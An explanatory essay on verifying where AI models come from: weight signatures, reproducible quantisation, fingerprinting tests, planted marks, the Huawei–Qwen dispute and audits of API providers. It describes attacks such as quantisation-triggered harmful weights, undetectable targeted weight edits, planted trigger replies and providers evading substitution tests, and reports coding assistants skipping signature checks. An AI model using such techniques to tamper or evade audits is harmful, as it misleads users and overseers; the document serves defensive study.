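A signature also doesn't show that the signer had a right to the model. The Llama3-V team could have signed its altered copy of MiniCPM, and the signature would have been valid. If OpenBMB had logged its own signature first, the log would have shown who published identical weights earlier, but Llama3-V's weights had been altered.

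Theft of a key or login is just as hard to detect from the signature. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) points out that when a software registry signs whatever people upload, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one. The registry's signature is still useful against later tampering with the file.

A model can also go wrong before anyone signs it. Google says that users can trust a signed model if developers sign during training and users check it at every later step, but only "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy", which is a large assumption. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, which gives insiders less opportunity to change the weights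 unnoticed in between. But if someone sabotages the training itself, the company will sign the bad model in good faith.

Showing that a model is safe requires evidence separate from the signature on its weights. A tester can sign an attestation that a model with a certain hash achieved a certain score, and users can check who the tester was. The attestation serves much the same purpose as St Anthony's cross. It works better in one respect, because it stops matching as soon as anybody changes the model's files, whereas the cross stayed on an altered cask. Test results signed by the model's own developer are closer to a cooper's word about his own barrel.

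The Coalition for Secure AI's further claim that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" is hard to accept. A signature could help a developer show that a harmful file came from somebody else, but it would be equally good evidence that the developer did release one. The City wanted marks on casks for this second purpose.

### The cost of checking

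Creating the signature took about 9 milliseconds in Gan and Ghodsi's tests on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Hashing takes much longer because the computer has to read every byte of the model. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the GPU. It splits the model into small blocks, hashes many of them at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, with the largest gain coming from a hash function called SHA-3. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special circuits to compute, the various designs were 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the same GPU. The largest model they tested takes up 8.6 gigabytes, while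 Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 180 times that size.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara of Intel, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to check a 100-gigabyte model, and possibly tens of minutes for a one-terabyte model. The paper says that a GPU can check 100 gigabytes in seconds.

Their estimates do not quite agree with each other. They also say that an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, fast enough to check 100 gigabytes in only 36 to 72 seconds. At that speed, checking Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take roughly 9 to 19 minutes. Downloading it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about three and a half hours, so a single check after the download adds fairly little time.

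Hashing time matters more to a company that checks a model every time it loads one, which is worth doing because somebody could alter the files after an earlier check. A GPU is well suited to the hashing, since the weights have to go there anyway before the model can run. But however fast the GPU hashes, a terabyte takes about half a minute to reach it at the 32 gigabytes a second that Spoczynski and Melara give for a typical connection.

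### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA says it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that it was the first major hub to offer signed models. Kaggle's trial showed that a hub can sign models without extra work for the people who upload them. There is little evidence that Hugging Face has adopted the OpenSSF standard for the models it hosts.

There doesn't seem to be a survey of how many published models are signed. The closest figures are for commits, the saved changes that make up a software project's history. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59 per cent. Almost all of the signed commits used older kinds of key, and only 0.02 per cent were in the family that includes Sigstore.

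Automatic signing can inflate such figures. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33 per cent of about 869,000 commits. Among only the commits that actual users had pushed, the share was 9.65 per cent. If model hubs begin to sign every upload, the number of signed models could rise quickly without any change in how developers guard their keys.

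Even less is known about how many people check signatures. A user who follows NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has to find a 64-character identifier, look up the matching version of the model, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate program. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares checksums, which are hashes for detecting damaged files, but does not check the signature. Many users probably do no further check. The instructions also tell users to download the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would keep an older copy of the certificate.

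AI systems that install software seem no more careful than people. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave several assistants software packages with signatures, attestations and similar evidence, some of it forged. In 2,114 trials, the assistants opened the evidence 16 times and never verified it. More expensive assistants did no better, although one cost 70 times as much as another. The study recommends that the program controlling the assistant run the check before every installation. The trials used software packages rather than AI models, but the advice probably applies to both, because people and programs will often skip a check they have to remember.

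### Signed weights and the weights people run

Many people who use open models on their own computers run a quantised copy, because the original is too large. Quantisation changes almost every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Somebody other than the developer usually makes the copy and can sign it, but the new signature shows only who made the copy. A dishonest quantiser could add a hidden behaviour and still give the copy a valid signature.

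An outsider can settle the matter by quantising the original again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often this would be possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a format popular for running models on personal computers, and kept the 198 that contained model weights. For each one they checked whether an outsider could find four things:

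- the original weights
- the version of the program that quantised them
- any calibration file, which records how much each weight matters so that the program can keep the important ones more precise
- the build environment, meaning the processor type and the settings used to compile the program

None of the 198 repositories disclosed everything, but 148 of them, about three quarters, lacked only the record of the program and its environment. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so no file could have disclosed everything on its own. The researchers therefore also searched the descriptions that publishers write for their models. Only 19 gave the program's version, and none recorded the full build environment.

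The build environment matters because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant figures and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.09. Some processors combine the two operations by default and others do not. During quantisation, such a small difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores. When Liu and Tsai quantised the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, three of the four formats they tried came out different, although nobody had tampered with anything.

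They then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories, all by one publisher. Using only the publisher's descriptions, they reproduced one. After adding the rounding setting and the publisher's exact recipe, which specifies how precisely to store each part of the model, they reproduced seven bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. The remaining file was made with an older version of the quantising program that adapted itself to the computer it was compiled on, and they could not identify that computer.

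The calibration file was a bigger obstacle. Liu and Tsai had the same text and model as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values they recalculated matched the publisher's exactly. Using their own file in place of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. Publishers therefore need to release the file itself and record its hash.

#### Could a statistical check be enough?

A verifier who cannot reproduce a file exactly might still accept one that is very close. Liu and Tsai tested this by making small random changes to a quantised model. Because honest copies already differ slightly, a cheat could alter almost 0.2 per cent of the weights without being noticed. In a model of 1.5 billion weights, that allowed about two million changes.

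A cheat who chose the changes carefully could have a greater effect with fewer of them. In one test, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" while staying below every threshold in their statistical checks. An exact comparison of hashes would have detected the change.

Checking a random part of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If a cheat has altered *m* of the file's *N* blocks and a verifier checks *k* at random, the chance of finding an altered block is at most *km*/*N*. With ten altered blocks in a million, checking 10,000 would catch the cheat less than 10 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent would mean checking about 260,000.

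#### Rebuilding in public

Liu and Tsai's proposed remedy begins with a setting that stops the program from combining the two operations. In their tests, all four formats then came out identical on both computers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The quantising program did not use this setting by default, and a proposal to change that was still open in September 2026.

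Whoever quantises a model would also sign a manifest of everything used to make the quantised copy, including the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the build environment. Independent volunteers or companies could then rebuild the copy and publish their signed results in a transparency log. Ordinary users would only have to check the log to see whether the rebuilt files matched.

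Volunteers and companies already do something similar for Debian, a free operating system, by rebuilding it from its source code. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96 per cent of its packages come out the same. The evidence for models is much thinner, because their successful model rebuilds cover a few repositories by one publisher. A developer could also avoid much of the difficulty by quantising its own model and signing the result. Users would then have the developer's signature on the files they run, but they would still have to trust the developer that the quantised version corresponds to the original.

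Liu and Tsai acknowledge a more basic limit of rebuilding. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantises them. An honest rebuild would reproduce the harmful copy exactly, and the hashes would match.

### Fine-tuned models and signed chains

Fine-tuned weights no longer match the original signature either, and retraining the model is rarely a practical way to confirm where they came from. An outsider would need the training data, similar hardware and enough money to repeat the training, and randomness in the process could still produce different weights.

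Part of the link between a signed model and a modified version can survive. With low-rank adaptation, a developer leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate, much smaller file. The original signature remains valid for the original files, and the developer can sign the small file separately. If a developer changes only some layers of a model, hashes of individual layers would show which ones still match the original, but if the developer fine-tunes every layer, none would match. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to produce these layer hashes.

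The Coalition for Secure AI proposes signed chains for models derived from other models. Whoever makes a derivative would sign it along with a reference to the signed model it came from, so that users could trace it back to the first developer. This could work well among companies that want to show their sources. But Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5, and a signed chain would not have forced it to. A developer could also falsely cite a famous model to borrow some of its reputation, and the signature would show only who made the claim.

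### Bills of materials

A model's bill of materials lists its ingredients, such as the base model, the datasets and their licences. Software companies already use two formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both can describe AI models. The lists are useful because a computer can apply rules to them. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that checked a model's bill of materials before running it. They rejected the model because of its licence, although it was signed and would have passed if they had checked only the signature.

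The servers could apply the rule only to what the list contained. If the publisher had entered an acceptable licence by mistake or dishonestly, the model would presumably have passed. Liu and Tsai also found that the CycloneDX format does not require publishers to record the calibration file or enough of the build environment for others to repeat a quantisation. A user with a complete bill of materials could therefore still be unable to check the copy.

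### The draft for a model's whole life

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, is the most ambitious proposal. It would link signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the installation on a server and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so nobody could replace an earlier record without breaking the chain.

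For quantised models, the record would include the hashes of the original and the copy, the hash of the quantising program, and how much the weights in each layer had changed. A verifier could reject a copy whose weights had changed too much. This would catch careless tampering, but a harmful change can stay within such limits, as it did in Liu and Tsai's altered model. They also note that a program's hash identifies the program but doesn't provide instructions for building an equivalent one on another computer. Both problems seem fixable if the draft required the calibration file and the build settings.

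The link between the training data and the weights would be much harder to verify. Sharif's scheme combines the hashes of all the training documents into one value, using the same kind of tree as Sentry. A developer could then prove that a document was on the list without showing the rest. That would be useful in a copyright dispute if the developer admitted using the document. The scheme would not prove that a document was absent from the training, because a developer could train on it and leave it off the list. Nobody outside the company could retrain a large model to check.

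The draft also gives distillation and weight theft as reasons for the scheme, but signatures prevent neither. A stolen file keeps its valid signature, and a company that distils a rival's model can sign the new weights as its own. The March 2026 version was due to expire on 2 October, since such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors replace them.

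## Can a model's origin be recognised when it carries no signature?

A model's signature is a separate file, so anyone who passes on the model can leave it out. A cooper burnt or cut his mark into the wood, so a brewer who wanted to remove it had to shave down or replace the stave. He then risked the fine for using unmarked casks, whereas an unsigned model arouses little suspicion because honest developers publish unsigned models too.

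A model that carries no signature usually still contains some evidence of where it came from. Anyone who has the files of two models can compare their weights. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can still compare its model's answers with those of other models. Some developers also plant a watermark before release so that they can look for it later.

### Separate random starts

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, which differ at the start of training only in the random numbers they are given. Those numbers help determine which role each unit takes on during training. If two companies train the same design on the same data from separate random starts, the 17th unit in one model has no special connection with the 17th unit in the other. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, and most units keep their roles.

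*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this difference. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two sets of weights are independent, as they would be after separate random starts. The software compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the matching layer of the other, finds the best overall pairing, and measures how closely that pairing follows the original order.

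Suppose a layer has only five units. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, the software will probably pair the first unit with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If the models are unrelated, all 120 possible pairings are equally likely, so the probability of a perfect match is 1 in 120, or 0.8 per cent. This is the p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as closely. With ten units, the p-value of a perfect match would be 1 in 3,628,800. Real layers have so many units that even an imperfect match can give a tiny p-value, and the test combines the evidence from all the layers.

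The p-value is valid whatever data the models learned from. This is a great advantage because many developers train on much the same internet text. To check it, Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four tests at four stages of training. The lowest of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising among that many.

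They then ran the test on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. The p-values were below about 2 in 10³⁰⁸, too small for the software to store. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens (the short units of text that models process) beyond Llama 2's own training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to the largest Llama 2.

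The p-values are exact only if the models share a design and nobody has deliberately disguised the weights. Zhu and colleagues also offer a version of the test that needs neither condition. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as p-values should be, and its results on related pairs were close to zero. The researchers also applied it to parts of a model separately, to work out which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

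A positive result shows that two models are connected, but not which came first. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. Release dates or a transparency log would be needed to establish the order. The test counts a distilled model as independent because its weights were initialised at random, separately from the original's, whereas Cisco's definition of shared provenance includes distillation. Two experts could therefore agree on all the facts about a pair of models but disagree about whether they are related.

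### A perfect score on 150 pairs

The best published results for weight fingerprints come from *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. The method compares the parts of two models that determine which earlier words each takes into account. It first lines up the models' internal dimensions, which may be in different orders, and then gives a similarity score out of 100. The calculation takes under 30 seconds on one gaming graphics card.

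The researchers collected 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change:

- ordinary fine-tuning
- long further training, in one case on 5.5 trillion tokens
- reinforcement learning
- adding the ability to handle images or sound
- pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller
- upcycling, which uses an ordinary model's weights to start a mixture-of-experts model, one with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them at a time

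They also compared 90 unrelated pairs of models, and their method separated these perfectly from the derivatives. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it caught every derivative, while the earlier methods HuRef and REEF caught 87 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. REEF gave some unrelated pairs scores above 95, which could easily have led to false accusations.

Ninety unrelated pairs are too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 3 per cent, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 90 independent trials. The 90 pairs also came from only 20 models, so the trials were not independent.

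The gap between the scores is more reassuring than the number of pairs. Sixteen derivatives of Llama 2 all scored above 96, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5. But one heavily pruned Llama model scored only about 4. I calculated that score from its distance from the unrelated pairs, which Zeng and colleagues report in standard deviations. A slightly more drastic change might have hidden the connection.

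Wang, Ma and colleagues propose another weight fingerprint, GhostSpec, which also needs no training data. All these methods need the weights of both models, so an outsider can't use them on a model that a company offers only through an API.

### Comparing answers

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tried to identify derivative models solely from their responses to prompts. They gave each model the same random scraps of text and recorded the next token it produced. They avoided scraps with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would complete those the same way.

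Two models can agree fairly often without being related, so the researchers also measured how often the suspect agreed with a set of control models. They identified a candidate as the suspect's origin only if the suspect agreed with it significantly more often than with every control. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the candidate 400 times and with the closest control 300 times. The difference is about 4.7 times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the suspect agreed with the candidate only 310 times, the difference would be half a standard error, and the researchers would not identify the candidate as the origin.

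Nikolić and colleagues used more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts for each model, they found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of their claims that one model was derived from another were correct. When they already had a particular parent in mind, almost all of these claims were correct.

On the set of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives the test caught from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent. With more data the test picks up fainter similarities, and some of these are real but unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models may agree because they were trained on the same textbooks.

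The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than one accusation in ten was correct on the set of smaller models, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. If the controls are all general models, two unrelated coding models can look suspiciously alike. The researchers set their significance level at 5 per cent, but that accounts only for chance variation in the prompts, not for a bad choice of controls or a customer who alters a model's answers to avoid detection. They did not test such alterations.

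### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid the problem of similar training data. A palimpsest is a parchment scraped clean and reused, with traces of the older text remaining. Similarly, a language model retains a faint trace of the order in which it received its training data, because models tend to assign a slightly higher probability to passages from late in training than to earlier ones.

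Developers usually shuffle their training data. An unrelated model may have been trained on the same documents, but it could match the shuffled order only by luck. A developer can therefore measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each passage and check whether the probabilities tend to be higher for passages that came later in the developer's own training run.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between about 0.001 and 0.1, but it can be detected over many passages. Over 1,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 is about 0.3 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. Over a million passages, it is about 10 standard errors from zero, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

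Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers publish their training data. For 35 of them, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million. In the three least conclusive cases, the training that obscured the model's origin had also made it much worse than its parent at predicting ordinary text.

The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, which states that the developers trained the model on a version of their dataset without duplicates. The researchers found overwhelming evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it had been trained on the version with duplicates. Nobody had alleged fraud, and many researchers had used the model to study how training works. A signed attestation would have contained the same mistake.

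The test's main drawback is that only someone who knows the order of the training data can run it, and most companies keep that order secret. The researchers suggest that a company could reveal the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could repeat the test. The test can also take a lot of querying. The researchers used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia derivative, 5 million for each OLMo derivative, and up to 256 million for a model with a great deal of later training.

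Researchers have also tried to recognise a model from text alone, without querying it. Their more sensitive method repeats the last part of the original model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, and checks whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens of text gave a typical p-value of about 0.001, but in a quarter of the trials it was 0.06 or more. That is enough to suggest that somebody's social media posts came from a particular model, but not to prove it.

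### Marks that a developer plants

A developer who wants stronger evidence can plant it, for example by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. If the reply is a random ten-digit number, an unrelated model has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it in one try. OpenBMB unintentionally had similar evidence against Llama3-V, because it had trained its own model to read ancient bamboo script and had never announced that ability.

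The developer has to plant the mark before releasing the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because it means altering a model that may otherwise be finished. Zeng and colleagues add that the extra training needed to plant the mark can make the model slightly worse, and that the mark may not survive heavy training afterwards.

A secret reply is also hard to use as public proof, because the developer has to reveal the prompt, and anyone running a copy of the model can then stop it from giving that reply. A rival might also suspect that the developer had searched for an odd reply after the dispute began. The developer could guard against that by recording a hash of the prompt and reply in a transparency log before release, and revealing the prompt and reply only when necessary.

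It can also be hard to tell who made a model that carries two marks. Someone who takes another company's model can add their own mark and claim to have made the model. Both marks would be genuine, and again only a dated record would show which came first. The City would have faced much the same question if it had found two coopers' marks on one barrel.

### Further training, merging and distillation

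Some of these signs last much longer than others, and distillation is the hardest case for all of them.

| Change to the model | Weight fingerprint | Output fingerprint | Planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Survived up to 5.5 trillion tokens | Usually survives fine-tuning, but weakens | Often fades |
| Merging | Probably survives in the parts reused | Survived averaging in a few tests | Uncertain |
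| Distillation | Lost, because the weights are new | Some resemblance may remain | Depends on whether the new model learns it |

There is little evidence on whether the origins of merged models can be recognised. Kuditipudi and colleagues included some models made by averaging several sets of fine-tuned weights, and Zhu and colleagues detected layers from Mistral 7B inside StripedHyena, a model with a partly different design. Neither study was designed to test models blended from many unrelated sources. The right answer for such a model may be to name several parents, each of which contributed a share.

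After distillation, a tester can examine only a model's behaviour, and it is hard to tell whether the model learned from another model's answers or from similar data. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* illustrates the difficulty by identifying which models in a catalogue of 1,159 most resemble NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up 14.9 per cent of the catalogue, but 28.1 per cent of the closest matches for the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Qwen's weights. For the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on its own weights, Qwen models still make up 20.4 per cent of the closest matches.

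Training on text written by Qwen models could explain that second figure, but so could other shared data or similar methods. Cisco cautions that its results agree with the documented family tree but do not independently reconstruct how the models were trained.

### One per cent of 10,000

Even a test that rarely flags unrelated models can flag more of them than derivatives when derivatives are rare. Suppose a developer tests a public hub containing 10,000 unrelated models and 20 derivatives of its own model. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the unrelated models and detects 18 of the derivatives, it will flag about 118 models, of which only 18, or about 15 per cent, are derivatives.

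| False-positive rate | Unrelated models flagged | Real derivatives flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 18 | 95% |

The same test is much more convincing for a single suspected model. If other evidence already makes it 50 per cent likely that a model is a copy, and the test catches 90 per cent of copies, a positive result raises the probability to about 99 per cent. A positive result from a search of a whole hub should therefore probably lead to further checks, while one from a test that follows a specific complaint can carry more weight.

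For the same reason, the share of correct accusations that Nikolić and colleagues report, 90 to 95 per cent, would be lower on a hub where nearly all the models were unrelated to the candidate parent. Most of the models they tested were derivatives.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of models, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag about one of the 100 models that the first test wrongly flagged. But if both tests compare answers, shared training data may cause the same errors in both, and the second test could wrongly flag most of the 100 again.

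Tests with exact p-values largely avoid false alarms. At a threshold of 1 in 100 million, a search of 10,000 unrelated models would produce a false alarm about once in 10,000 searches. The remaining risk is an ordinary mistake, such as testing the wrong file or relying on documentation like Pythia's.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of searching among several possible parents. Its method picks out a model that is significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, sets it aside, and repeats the test until no such model is left. The models set aside form a short list that includes every true relative, at a confidence level chosen in advance. At 95 per cent, the chance that the list misses a relative is at most 5 per cent. This confidence level applies to the list as a whole and is not the probability that each model on it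 is a relative, so a company should not treat a model's inclusion as proof of copying.

### Huawei, Alibaba and a correlation of 0.927

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Huawei had trained it on its own Ascend chips, which it was promoting as an alternative to NVIDIA's. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the technical report by Huawei's Pangu team, presents a new way of grouping the model's sub-networks to spread work evenly across chips.

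Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group accused Huawei of building Pangu by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and of fabricating parts of its technical report. Little is known about the accusers. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

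Each layer of a language model has four large grids of weights, called query, key, value and output, that govern how the model relates words to each other. Yoon and colleagues calculated each grid's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. For each type of grid, this gave one number per layer, forming a curve across the model. They then rescaled the curves and measured how closely Pangu's followed Qwen's.

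The correlations were 0.867 for the query grids, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves had exactly the same shape. Most other pairs of models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also remained similar in known derivatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own.

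The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". After readers commented on the paper, the accusers reported similar patterns in several other parts of the model. *LLM-Fingerprint*, sweetsky123's later copy of the accusers' GitHub page, mentions messages from people who claimed to be on Huawei's team and confirmed the accusation, but says the accusers could not verify their identities. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) also notes press reports of a former employee who said that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

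Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. Alibaba had made no comment by 7 July. By then the original GitHub page had disappeared, and the people who re-uploaded it did not know why.

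The copyright notice is weak evidence of where the weights came from. A company can use another's published code to run or train a model whose weights began as random numbers, much as a cooper could borrow a neighbour's tools to build his own barrel. The notice would also be there if the company had kept the credits in the borrowed code.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, but critics on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations are not enough to show that two models are related. They had a point, because the measure reduces each grid of millions of weights to a single number and then compares only the shape of the curve those numbers form across layers. Two curves can match closely just because both rise. For example, if the standard deviations in four layers were 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 10, 20, 30 and 45 in another, the correlation would be 0.99.

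Models with similar designs and training methods might produce similar curves without sharing any weights. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and they took this as normal for models from one company with similar methods. If so, a correlation of 0.927 is high but not far outside what a shared method might produce. The matching patterns in other parts of the model add less evidence than they seem to, because the same shared method could explain them all. The paper also shows signs of haste, such as giving Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

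Zeng and colleagues later tested the HonestAGI measure on their 150 pairs. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it caught 75 per cent of all derivatives and 80 per cent of the upcycled ones. The measure therefore gives real information about descent, but the related pairs were on average only 1.4 standard deviations from the unrelated ones, compared with about 300 for their own method. Their list of pairs does not include Pangu and Qwen.

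The high correlation was a good reason to investigate Huawei's account, but not enough to declare it a fraud. Better tests could probably settle the matter. Both companies have published their models' weights, so anyone could apply the methods of Zhu or Zeng and their colleagues, although published results of such tests are hard to find. Alibaba could also check whether Pangu retains a trace of the order of Qwen's training data.

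### Proving how a model was trained

Huawei could have answered the accusation more convincingly with evidence of the training itself. In a proof-of-training scheme, a developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A checker repeats the training for some of the intervals and sees whether each result matches the next checkpoint. If they all match, the developer has shown how training led from the first weights to the last.

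In a dispute about origin, the start of training matters most, because a dishonest developer could begin with somebody else's model and keep perfect records of everything afterwards. The checker therefore needs to confirm that the first checkpoint contains random numbers, for instance by generating them again from a recorded starting value, and should always repeat the training between the first checkpoint and the second.

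Checking a random sample of the rest is cheaper but less certain. If a developer divides the training into 1,000 intervals and fakes ten of them, a checker who repeats 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a fake. The check would cost 5 per cent as much as the original training, which is still a lot of money for a large model.

There is little sign that any large developer routinely uses such a scheme. Cost is one reason, and another is that the checker would need to see the training data, which companies guard for commercial and legal reasons. Small differences in rounding between chips can also make an honest repeat of the training come out slightly different, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatch, but not so much that a false claim would pass. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that would reveal neither the data nor the weights, but producing one for a very large model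 would add heavily to the cost of training it.

The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish much of what a checker would need, including training data and intermediate checkpoints. Few companies competing to sell models would want to reveal as much. A company could instead sign and log a hash of each checkpoint during training, and show the checkpoints to a trusted examiner only if somebody later challenged the model's origin. This would cost the company little and make inventing a training history after an accusation much harder.

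## How can a user check which model is answering?

A London innkeeper who bought ale by the barrel could look for the cooper's mark or measure the ale. A user of an online AI service receives only text, with no file to hash and no signature to check. The reply may include a model's name, but the company's software can put any name there.

A dishonest provider can save a lot of money by running a smaller model than the one it charges for. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes of memory, while the version with 70 billion takes up 140, about a sixth as much. Quantising the larger model to 8 bits would halve its size, and few users would notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses both tricks, as well as a milder one in which a provider reroutes requests to another version of the model when the right one is busy.

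### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even the right model can answer the same question differently each time, and one answer proves little. But a user can collect many answers from the service being checked and many from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same model. The trusted copy can be published weights that the user runs, or the developer's own service.

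Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected about ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia snippets and counted the positions at which pairs of continuations matched. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service match at only 14. The gap is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To check whether chance could explain it, the software can shuffle the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculate the gap each time. If only three shuffles give a gap of 12 or more, chance is a poor explanation.

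This test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against known changes such as quantisation. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one company serves it) for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and some were further from those weights than a different model would have been. The test could not show why any of them differed, and these services have probably changed since.

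### Replacing only some of the answers

A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a quantised copy and the rest from the real model, the same test flagged a substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model its name helps little, because a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually changed the reply.

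Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, simulated the same trick with newer models. They chose 25 questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong. They then replaced some of the real answers with a cheaper model's and counted how often their test detected the substitution.

| Share of answers replaced | Claude Haiku 4.5 posing as Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 posing as Astra | GPT-6 Luna posing as Astra |
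|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 47% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

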